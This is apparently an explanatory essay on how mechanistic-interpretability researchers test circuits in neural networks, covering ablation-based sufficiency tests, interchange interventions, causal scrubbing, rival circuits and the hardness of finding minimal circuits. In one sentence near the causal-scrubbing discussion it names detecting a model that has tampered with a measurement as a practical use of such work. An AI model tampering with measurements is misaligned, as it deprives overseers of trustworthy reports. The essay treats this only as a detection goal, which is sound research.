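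The random version comes from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). The method splits a network's weights into simple pieces and learns which pieces each input needs. A piece counts as unimportant for an input only if removing any amount of it, alone or together with any other unimportant pieces, leaves the output unchanged. Nobody can check every combination, so the method trains on random ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added combinations that gradient ascent selects to damage the output most.

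They justify the stricter test with a deliberately absurd explanation, which has a separate invented piece for every input in a dataset. Each piece produces the full model's output on its own input, and all the other pieces are called unimportant there. Removing all the unimportant pieces together always gives exactly the right output, yet the pieces form a giant lookup table that one could build without examining the model's internals. The explanation fails the stricter test because leaving some of the other pieces in place would generally interfere with the answer.

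Real decompositions also do poorly on the worst-case version. Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average at each token. Removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and removing them completely raised it to 2.94. The worst-case results depended on how long the search for a damaging combination ran.

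| Steps of search | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps the ablated model was therefore confidently wrong rather than just uninformed, although every removed piece was supposedly unimportant. This happened even though the method had trained the decomposition to withstand such searches.

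Complete robustness may be an unrealistic requirement. Parts of a network that have almost nothing to do with an input still add a little random interference, and a long enough search can find a combination of ablations that adds many small effects into a large one. One remedy, which the commenter also recommends, is to make the search choose a single combination for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise on each input separately. The results above already include such a restriction. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest covering the ablations that researchers will realistically perform, on the inputs they care about.

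The stricter test also partly measures completeness, not just sufficiency, because a circuit can pass only if it includes both the components that produce the behaviour and those that work against it. For example, an IOI circuit that left out the negative name movers could do very well on the usual test, but it would do worse whenever the stricter test switched them back on.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect that most subnetworks found by learning which parts to switch off would fail when only some of the other parts are off, because the search only checks them with everything else off. This prediction has not been tested on the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Switching off random subsets of the parts outside the circuit would be a first test that needs little compute. A circuit that fails on many random subsets has a serious problem, but one that fails only on a subset found after hundreds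 of steps of search may not.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues asked whether the other weakness of sufficiency tests, the altered inputs to kept nodes, can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one. They call this weakness context distortion.

They first removed the influence of search. They started from published circuits and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. Every new circuit was the same size as the original, because a smaller circuit would normally preserve less of the behaviour. They scored each circuit as in their comparison of discovered circuits, using $F$ for how close its probabilities are to the full model's and $Q$ for its answers. Higher is better for both, and a pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher $F$ and the other has the higher $Q$.

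With resampling for both scores, $F$ misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs, depending on the task. Among circuits found by automated methods, the rate was 13.2% to 24.4%, as reported earlier. Over all four search methods, changing the replacement for $F$ but not for $Q$ raised the rate from 18.0% with resampling to 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros. In the swapping experiment on Greater-Than, $F$ with zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher was 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

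The researchers tested whether altered inputs were the cause on 100 misranked pairs of circuits. In 53 pairs, an automated method had found both circuits. In the other 47, it had found one, and the other was the circuit already known for that task. For each pair, the researchers tried up to 50 random sets of connections. They restored each set to its normal values in both circuits, wherever a circuit had left those connections out, and checked whether $F$ now favoured the circuit with the higher $Q$. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring very few connections was enough, typically 17 into a single node.

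This is good evidence that a few altered inputs can decide which circuit looks better, but it doesn't show that restoring inputs usually fixes a ranking, because each pair had up to 50 chances and only one had to work. The test also included only pairs that had been misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap in $Q$ of at least half a percentage point. Geng and colleagues note that restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself.

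Another limit is that $Q$, the paper's measure of which circuit is really better, is itself a resampling test, so both $F$ and $Q$ score circuits whose remainder has been replaced. When $F$ also uses resampling, the two can disagree simply because one compares probabilities and the other counts answers, or because the prompts differ. When $F$ uses zeros or means, more frequent disagreement is unsurprising because $Q$ uses a different kind of replacement. The 41.2% therefore doesn't show that zero ablation is worse at finding the real mechanism, and resampling might have looked worse if $Q$ had used zero ablation.

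A circuit could also do well on both scores because the resampled inputs happen to suit it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with the model's behaviour, not whether a circuit is the actual mechanism. Any measure that runs the circuit alone has this limit, because something has to replace the rest of the model.

### What the result supports

A sufficiency result shows that the kept nodes can produce the behaviour on the tested inputs when the other nodes are replaced in the chosen way. If the replacements are zeros or fixed averages, it also shows that nothing outside the circuit has to supply information about the particular input. For example, if a pronoun circuit works without a certain attention head, choosing the pronoun doesn't require the information that head normally carries, though the full model may still use it. If the goal is to run the circuit by itself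 as a smaller model, it doesn't matter whether the full model works the same way.

The claim doesn't extend to other replacements without further tests. *Circuit Condensation*, for instance, states that its edge counts don't imply that the circuits would work with all other activity set to zero.

How strongly the result supports claims about the full model depends on how researchers found the circuit. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards through the model and looked at what its heads attend to, so they had reasons to believe in it apart from its score. When a search has optimised the score directly, a high score mostly shows that the search worked. Running the same search on nonsense tasks shows how small a circuit it can find when there is no real mechanism. Drori's circuit had 10 nodes for the real pronoun task and about 30 for the nonsense one, which is modest evidence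 that the smaller circuit uses something in the model.

Two other checks use the full model directly. One is to compare each kept node's values in the circuit with its values in the full model, which would expose a node like $N_2$. The other is to use the circuit to predict what the full model will do on new kinds of input, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. For example, if a circuit picks the opposite of the second name's gender, we would predict that the full model fails when both names have the same gender. Running the full model on a few such prompts is enough to show that this prediction is wrong.

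## Does ablation test the explanation or only the location?

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on certain nodes without showing what those nodes compute. Suppose a network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when $a + b > c + d$. Its circuit has two nodes, $P$ and $Q$, and it outputs "yes" when $P > Q$. A researcher guesses that $P$ computes $a + b$ and $Q$ computes $c + d$, but the nodes actually compute differences.

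| | $P$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | $a + b$ | $c + d$ |
| Network | $a - c$ | $d - b$ |

Both versions always give the same answer, because $a - c > d - b$ is a rearrangement of $a + b > c + d$. The circuit also passes both ablation tests. If the researcher ablates everything else, accuracy stays at 100%. If the researcher sets $P$ and $Q$ to their averages, which are both 0, the network always answers "no". Neither result depends on what the researcher believes about $P$ and $Q$, so a circuit with the right nodes can pass both tests even if the researcher's explanation of what they compute is wrong.

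Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *Position*. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, that supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts. In their view, it doesn't yet show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit, let alone how the circuit works.

### Interchange interventions

To test the explanation, researchers need an experiment whose predicted result depends on it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), write the explanation as a small algorithm and match each of its variables to part of the network. They then run both on one input, the base, but give one variable and its matching part the values they have on another input, the source. If the explanation is right, the algorithm and the network should produce the same output.

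In the example, let the base be $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ and the source be $(0, 0, 0, 0)$. The base's sums are 2 and 1, so the answer is "yes". Under the hypothesis, taking $P$ from the source changes the first sum from 2 to 0, so the answer should become "no". But $P$ is actually $a - c$, which is 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing. The network still answers "yes", and the hypothesis fails.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For a single node and a set of inputs $X$,

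$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{s}(b) = H_{s}(b)\big],$$

where $N_s(b)$ is the network's answer on base $b$ with the node's value taken from source $s$, $H_s(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching change, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree.

Over all 256 pairs of inputs, the hypothesis about sums scores 72% for $P$ and 72% for $Q$. As with faithfulness, these scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A network that always answered "no" would still agree with the algorithm 69% of the time. The correct hypothesis, which uses differences instead of sums, scores 100%.

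*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a small network that answered correctly on all four of its possible inputs but disagreed with the proposed algorithm on 6 of 32 swaps, an IIA of 81.25%. Training the network on the swaps then raised its IIA to 100% without changing its ordinary answers. Because this training changed the network to fit the algorithm, the higher score is not evidence that the algorithm explained the original network.

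Larger networks raise two further problems. First, a variable may not correspond to any single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore learns a rotation of the activations and swaps values along the rotated directions. It treats IIA as a matter of degree, since perfect agreement is unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks. Second, researchers have to guess which algorithm to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who guess wrong can miss an existing structure. A low score is therefore evidence against the explanation tested, but it doesn't rule out another simple one.

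Like resample ablation, swaps give each node only values that it takes on some real input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks, though Li and Janson's objection to resampling also applies to swaps.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation at once. It makes as many swaps as possible that should not matter if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the behaviour survives.

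1. State what each important node represents and which earlier nodes it gets that information from. Everything else counts as unimportant.
2. Pick a random reference input and note its right answer.
3. Start at the output. For each important node that feeds into it, pick a random donor input that matches the reference on whatever the node is supposed to represent.
4. Compute that node's value by repeating the process one level down, with the donor as the new reference, until reaching the input.
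5. Wherever a node also receives something unimportant, take that from a completely random input.
6. Score the final output against the right answer for the original reference, and average over many runs.

In the example, take the reference $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, for which the right answer is "yes". Its sum $a + b$ is 1, so the hypothesis permits any donor with the same sum, such as $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. But this swap changes $P$ from 1 to −1, and with $Q$ still at 0, the network outputs "no". Scrubbing both nodes over all inputs reduces accuracy from 100% to 72%, only slightly above the 69% from always answering "no". Under the correct hypothesis, the donor has to match on $a - c$, and accuracy stays at 100%.

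The method doesn't require anyone to say how a node encodes its information, only which inputs should be interchangeable. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also reports a test in the method's favour, using a program built to add four digits from left to right. The program was scrubbed under all 24 hypotheses about the order of addition. The correct order had an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the first two digits in the proposed order made no difference, as expected, and the error grew as the proposed order got further from the real one.

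### Matching brackets

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. Earlier work suggested that two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one, and that a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

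The score is the percentage of performance recovered, with the model's loss on shuffled answers as the baseline.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus where the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus where the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these together | 72% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more detailed, because each extra claim permits more swaps and any mistake in the claim lowers the score. The researchers concluded that the explanation was roughly right but wrong in some details.

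Even 72% is less impressive than it looks, because it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and predicting that probability for every string would give a loss of only about 0.57. The researchers acknowledged that the scrubbed model did worse than a constant prediction, but argued that the model is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected it to beat the constant easily after recalibration. The accuracy figures give them some support, since the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%.

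A hypothesis can also score highly while missing a detail. The first version left out the check on the opening parenthesis and still recovered 88%. Adding that check raised the score to 93%, but one could not have told from the 88% alone that a check was missing. In this dataset, many features of a string correlate with whether it is balanced, so a nearly right description scores almost as well as the right one.

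The researchers had more success using the scores to improve an explanation. They studied induction in a two-layer language model, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Their first account of where the induction heads get their information recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account that included several other routes for the information recovered 86%.

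### Wrong explanations that pass

Scrubbing and interchange interventions can disagree about the same hypothesis. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, showed that each of the methods they compared accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, while interchange interventions also make swaps that should change it. But scrubbing randomises everything the researcher has called unimportant, whereas interchange interventions leave the rest of the network running on the base input.

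Suppose a researcher proposes that $P$ and $Q$ each store all four inputs and that the network computes its answer from the copy in $P$. Donors must now match the reference on all four inputs, so scrubbing changes nothing and accuracy stays at 100%. The hypothesis scores only 72% under interchange interventions, because replacing $P$ with its value from a source often fails to produce the source's answer.

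Vague explanations pass scrubbing just as easily. If the researcher treats the whole network as a single node that computes whether $a + b > c + d$, scrubbing only swaps outputs between inputs with the same answer, so accuracy is again 100%. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't distinguish adding from subtracting. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that this mistake is easy to make when there is one obvious way to compute something. It recommends making the claim more specific, and points out that methods that agree on the test inputs may behave very differently on others. A commenter thought it was enough for researchers to record which nodes each claim is about. That would stop them from overstating a result, but it wouldn't tell them which method the network uses.

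More seriously, an explanation can pass scrubbing even if it gets the network's outputs wrong. In an example from the same post, a program should add three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but its result is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the final number, so scrubbing replaces it with the final number from a random input.

| Final number | Share of runs | Error before | Error after |
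|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 before and after, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. This could only happen because the program was already making mistakes, so some of its answers could improve. The problem is more likely when a model does poorly on the task.

Looking at each input separately exposes the mistake, since half of the runs change their error by 2. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, suggested instead choosing the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. Here those swaps raise the average error to 3. One of the post's authors agreed that this would work on their examples, but expected the worst case to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

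### Does an explanation have to cover the noise?

A commenter on the post asked why scrubbing compares two average losses. It would be more natural to compare the scrubbed model's output with the original's on each input, for example by KL divergence, so that errors can't cancel.

The reply was that this would be too strict. Networks contain interference, in which one feature slightly disturbs the computation of another. If the disturbance is effectively random, scrubbing it changes the output on nearly every input and increases the divergence. But understanding the disturbance wouldn't help predict whether the model's main mechanism will work on new data. A researcher who wants to know why a model does well on average shouldn't have to explain things that don't affect the average.

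The commenter didn't accept this, arguing that if the disturbance changes the outputs, the hypothesis has left out something the network does. Leftover memorisation might do no net harm on the test data but ruin performance elsewhere, and a rule that hardly helps on the test data might be essential on other data. The commenter also worried that researchers could dismiss any failure of their explanation as a small random fluctuation.

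Suppose the network that compares sums answers "yes" when $P - Q$ is above 0.5. This threshold doesn't change any answers, because $P - Q$ is always a whole number. Suppose also that an irrelevant fifth input, $e$, interferes by adding $0.1e$ to $P$. If $e$ is never above 4 in the test data, it adds at most 0.4 and can't change any answer. Scrubbing $e$ leaves accuracy at 100%, though the divergence is above zero. But if $e$ reaches 6 in use, it adds 0.6, and the network answers "yes" when the two sums are equal.

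Each side is right about a different question. An explanation of the network's accuracy on the test data can leave out $e$, but an explanation meant to predict its answers on other data must include $e$ unless there is reason to think it will stay small. Whether something is noise depends on the inputs as well as the network, and researchers can test this by scrubbing the supposed noise on several kinds of data.

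### How recent circuits do

Researchers can't run these tests on many circuits yet, because nobody has said what the nodes represent. For example, there is no explanation for scrubbing to check in the 200-neuron agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B until someone labels the neurons.

Gao and colleagues described the nodes in three small circuits from weight-sparse transformers, spending about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit. They checked the descriptions by patching activations by hand, but still write that full confidence in the circuits requires some variant of causal scrubbing.

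One of their experiments comes close to an interchange intervention. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they took a node that distinguishes double from single quotation marks and shifted it from its value for a double-quoted string towards its value for a single-quoted one. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment with a node that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" had a weaker effect. These results are good evidence for the labels on the two nodes, but the test is much easier to pass than scrubbing because it changes one node at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact.

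An explanation of the circuit that counts nested brackets would probably have trouble passing full scrubbing, because the circuit's depth signal weakens as a list gets longer. If the label is simply "nesting depth", scrubbing may replace the value from a short list with one from a long list at the same depth, and the model should then make the same mistake it makes on long lists. To pass, the label would have to include the length of the list. Gao and colleagues list this as a general limitation, since a feature that carries information in its strength needs an explanation of how strong it is as well as when it is active.

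Shlegeris has since become more pessimistic, writing in a later comment on the original post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that nobody was expected to. On this view, researchers should judge work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. Another commenter replied that scrubbing had worked fairly well on toy models, including on a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic. The commenter also suggested that the method had not caught on partly because researchers who use it keep finding that their explanations are not very faithful.

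## Can rival circuits pass the same tests?

Two circuits made of different parts of a model can both pass every test that researchers have run. The evidence then doesn't identify the circuit, in the statistical sense of the word. For example, knowing only that $a + b = 5$ doesn't identify $a$, because every value of $a$ fits with some value of $b$. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but a measurement of $a - b$ would.

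Several subgraphs may reproduce the same behaviour, and more than one explanation of what the nodes compute may fit a single subgraph.

### Counting every candidate

Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on. They ran every possible circuit with all other nodes and edges deleted, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer.

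They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count values above 0.3 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only values above 0.7. Choices like this multiply from layer to layer, and the circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

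Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that matches it. A network can compute XOR in more than one way, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They tested two algorithms and found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. So perfect accuracy on this test doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm fits.

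Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute up to four gates at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity.

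The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked when given the signals from the earlier layers. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the whole network.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. The whole network is one of the perfect circuits, and adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit produces another. XOR is also an easy test to pass because, apart from noise, it has only four inputs with a yes-or-no answer each, so random guessing gets all four right one time in 16. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

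### One network, one test after another

Stricter tests might break such ties. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026) is the fourth post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", which runs a succession of tests on candidate circuits in a small XOR network. The series first compares sets of nodes, keeping as many edges as possible between the nodes in each set. Two sets, numbered 34 and 44, did best.

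| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Same answers on the four normal inputs | Tie |
| Same answers on noisy inputs | No clear winner |
| Same answers on unusual inputs, such as 10 in place of 1 | No clear winner |
| Change a shared node, normal values | 34 slightly ahead |
| Change a shared node, extreme values | Most candidates pass |
| Change an excluded node, normal values | Both pass |
| Change an excluded node, extreme values | Both fail |
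| Swap the circuit's values between two inputs | Tie |
| Swap the remainder's values between two inputs | 34 wins |
| Compare different edges among the nodes of 34 | Tie |

On noisy inputs, set 34 matched the full model's answers more often, but its logits seemed to follow the full model's less closely on one of the four inputs, so the ranking depended on the measure. The series also repeated these tests on a network trained without noise, where the candidates differed more. There, set 44 handled noise better than set 47, another candidate, but set 47 did better on unusual inputs. More varied inputs revealed differences between the candidates, but none was consistently best.

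The next tests set a node to the same value in the full model and in the subcircuit, then compared how their outputs changed. With normal values, set 34 followed the full model a little more closely. Extreme values made the candidates harder to tell apart, probably because the neurons' response levels off at those values for all of them.

If the excluded nodes don't matter, changing them should not change the full model's answer. The answer stayed the same when those nodes were set to normal values, but every candidate failed the test with extreme values. These failures are weaker evidence against the candidates than they may seem, because an excluded node is still connected to the output, and a large enough value can change the answer even if the node's normal variation never does.

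The fourth post then mixed two runs of the network, one on the original input and one on an altered input. Putting the circuit's original values into the altered run restored the original answer, and putting its altered values into the original run destroyed that answer. Several node sets scored perfectly on both tests, so these tests of sufficiency and necessity could not distinguish between them.

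Doing the same with the remainder broke the tie. If a circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still give the original answer when the remainder takes its altered values, and restoring the remainder's original values shouldn't bring that answer back. Set 34 alone had the highest score on both tests.

This probably added something because it holds a different part of the model fixed, even though it combines original values in the circuit with altered values in the remainder, as before. Overwriting the circuit's nodes protects them from changes in the remainder. If the remainder is overwritten instead, the circuit's nodes recompute from the inputs they now receive, so a circuit that relies on outside signals can fail.

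The different sets of edges within set 34 all scored the same. If the swaps overwrite whole nodes, as the post's description suggests, this tie was inevitable, because circuits with the same nodes undergo the same experiment. Ablating individual edges might separate them, but the post proposes studying the network's weights directly instead. Set 34 also won on only four inputs to one network, so the result shows that testing the remainder can break a tie, but not how often it will.

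### Searching again with different data or settings

In a language model, researchers can look for rivals by repeating the search under slightly different conditions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

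$$J = \frac{s}{n_1 + n_2 - s},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of edges in the two circuits and $s$ is the number they share.

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 edges have 128 distinct edges between them, so their index is 72/128, or 0.56. The overlap averaged 0.56 when the researchers repeatedly sampled with replacement from the same set of prompts and ran the search on each sample. It was higher when they generated new sets of prompts (0.79) or reworded the prompts (0.80).

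Searches can select different circuits partly because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. Many searches save time by estimating effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but an edge near the cut-off can still fall on either side of it.

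Changing the search settings could make an even bigger difference. For the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two configurations of one method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so by this measure the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

In the most extreme result, on IOI in the same model, two circuits had just one edge in common. This result is less informative because each circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. When both circuits fail, low overlap shows that the search is unstable, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has two good explanations.

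The Jaccard index also weights all edges equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this might hide a stable core surrounded by edges that vary.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a core in their copying task, where the model continues a repeated sequence. They used four groups of words, from rare to common, and a fifth that mixed them. They ran three searches for each group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Every circuit did better than 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

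The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for the same condition. Yet circuits did about as well on the test data from another search as on the test data from their own search.

The differences between word groups also had little effect on performance. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. This raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition where they had found the added edges. Edges selected for at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, gave similar results.

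Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits carry out the same computation. Removing any one circuit destroyed the behaviour, which fits this view. If the model had a second complete route that shared no edges with the removed circuit, the behaviour should have survived.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to recall a word from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation showed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference, though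 it might miss a subtle one.

The evidence from replacing internal states is weaker. When the researchers replaced a model's internal state at the last word with its state on a different group of words, the four larger models gave the answer that matched the new state at least 94% of the time. But this worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. The result suggests that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it doesn't show that they find it in the same way.

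In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were also both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. Pairs from different word groups agreed at least as often as pairs from the same group, which is evidence against a difference between groups. The overall agreement is weak evidence that any two circuits work alike, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of examples even if their errors were unrelated.

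The study makes a good case that a difference in edges is not enough to show a difference in mechanism, and that rare and common words don't need separate circuits. It makes a less complete case that all the circuits for a model work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues list three possible sources of the variation: noise in the search, several equally good circuits, and several independent routes within the model. They say their results directly support only the first two.

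Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so the thousands of rival explanations they count for XOR needn't be thousands of different mechanisms.

### Five statistical tests

A circuit can have rivals and still be far better than chance. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five tests of how good a circuit is. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher keeps unless the data make it implausible.

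| Test | Null hypothesis | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on about half of inputs (40% to 60%) | Keep it |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Keep it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a randomly added edge, in over 90% of comparisons | Keep it for every edge |
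| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of comparisons | Reject it |

In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit. A circuit passes if the data don't contradict that description, so a flawed circuit could pass because there were too few data to reveal the flaw. Shi and colleagues note that they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. In the last two tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, and a circuit passes only if the data contradict it.

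The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 lower on every input fails, while one that scores 5 higher on half the inputs and 5 lower on the rest passes.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled by Tracr, for which the right circuit is known. Two more, the induction circuit (which repeats an earlier sequence) and the docstring circuit, came from toy transformers. The last two, for IOI and Greater-Than, came from GPT-2 small.

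| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues found substantial failures on minimality. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit without much effect on faithfulness.

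The circuits did much better against random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits that researchers had discovered did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed this removal test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

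For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit when the replacement values came from an edited prompt, but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

None of the five tests checks whether the circuit is unique. Random controls are unlikely to include a rival even when many exist. Suppose one in a million 30-node circuits works as well as the published one. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ possible 30-node circuits, so over $10^{81}$ would be rivals, but a sample of 100 random circuits would include one only about once in 10,000 tries. The same limit applies to the 100 random controls for each of the 75 copying circuits. Those controls show that the search did better than chance, but they don't rule out other circuits that work equally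 well.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Researchers cannot always choose between rival circuits by picking the smallest one that works. Several might tie for smallest, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding the smallest is infeasible in general. Even for a single input to a multilayer perceptron, finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case without its running time growing explosively as networks get larger. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

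The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and several standard kinds of guaranteed approximation are also intractable. Finding a circuit that works for all possible inputs appears to be even harder. Counting the sufficient circuits is intractable too, so there is no efficient general way to find out how many rivals a circuit has.

An easier goal is what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break that behaviour. We can find one by removing neurons one at a time until none are left. The behaviour is present at the start and, we can assume, absent at the end, so it must disappear at some step. The neurons left just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit. The next neuron removed is essential to that circuit, though the others may not be.

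Adolfi and colleagues argue that common pruning methods, like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used, are suited to finding circuits of this kind. Such methods go through components one at a time and remove each one whose removal has little effect. This would help explain why circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the search settings.

The proofs concern the hardest possible cases, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise, but they recommend looking for such structure and for more modest questions that algorithms can answer.

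### When uniqueness matters

Physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to question whether a unique explanation of a network is achievable. They also suggest that one may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control the model.

But the comparison with physics holds only if the rival circuits' outputs always match, and they usually match only on the inputs and ablations that researchers have tried. The outputs of Drori's pronoun circuits, for example, no longer matched when both names had the same gender. A good way to rule out some rivals is therefore to find inputs on which their outputs differ and run the full model on those inputs.

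Researchers who want to run a circuit by itself as a smaller model can use any adequate circuit, provided that they test it on the kind of input it will receive. The same is true if they only want a place to intervene and can test the intervention directly. Uniqueness matters more for claims about how the full model reaches its answer, or claims that two models use different mechanisms. It also matters to anyone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing the circuit, because the model may have another way to produce it.

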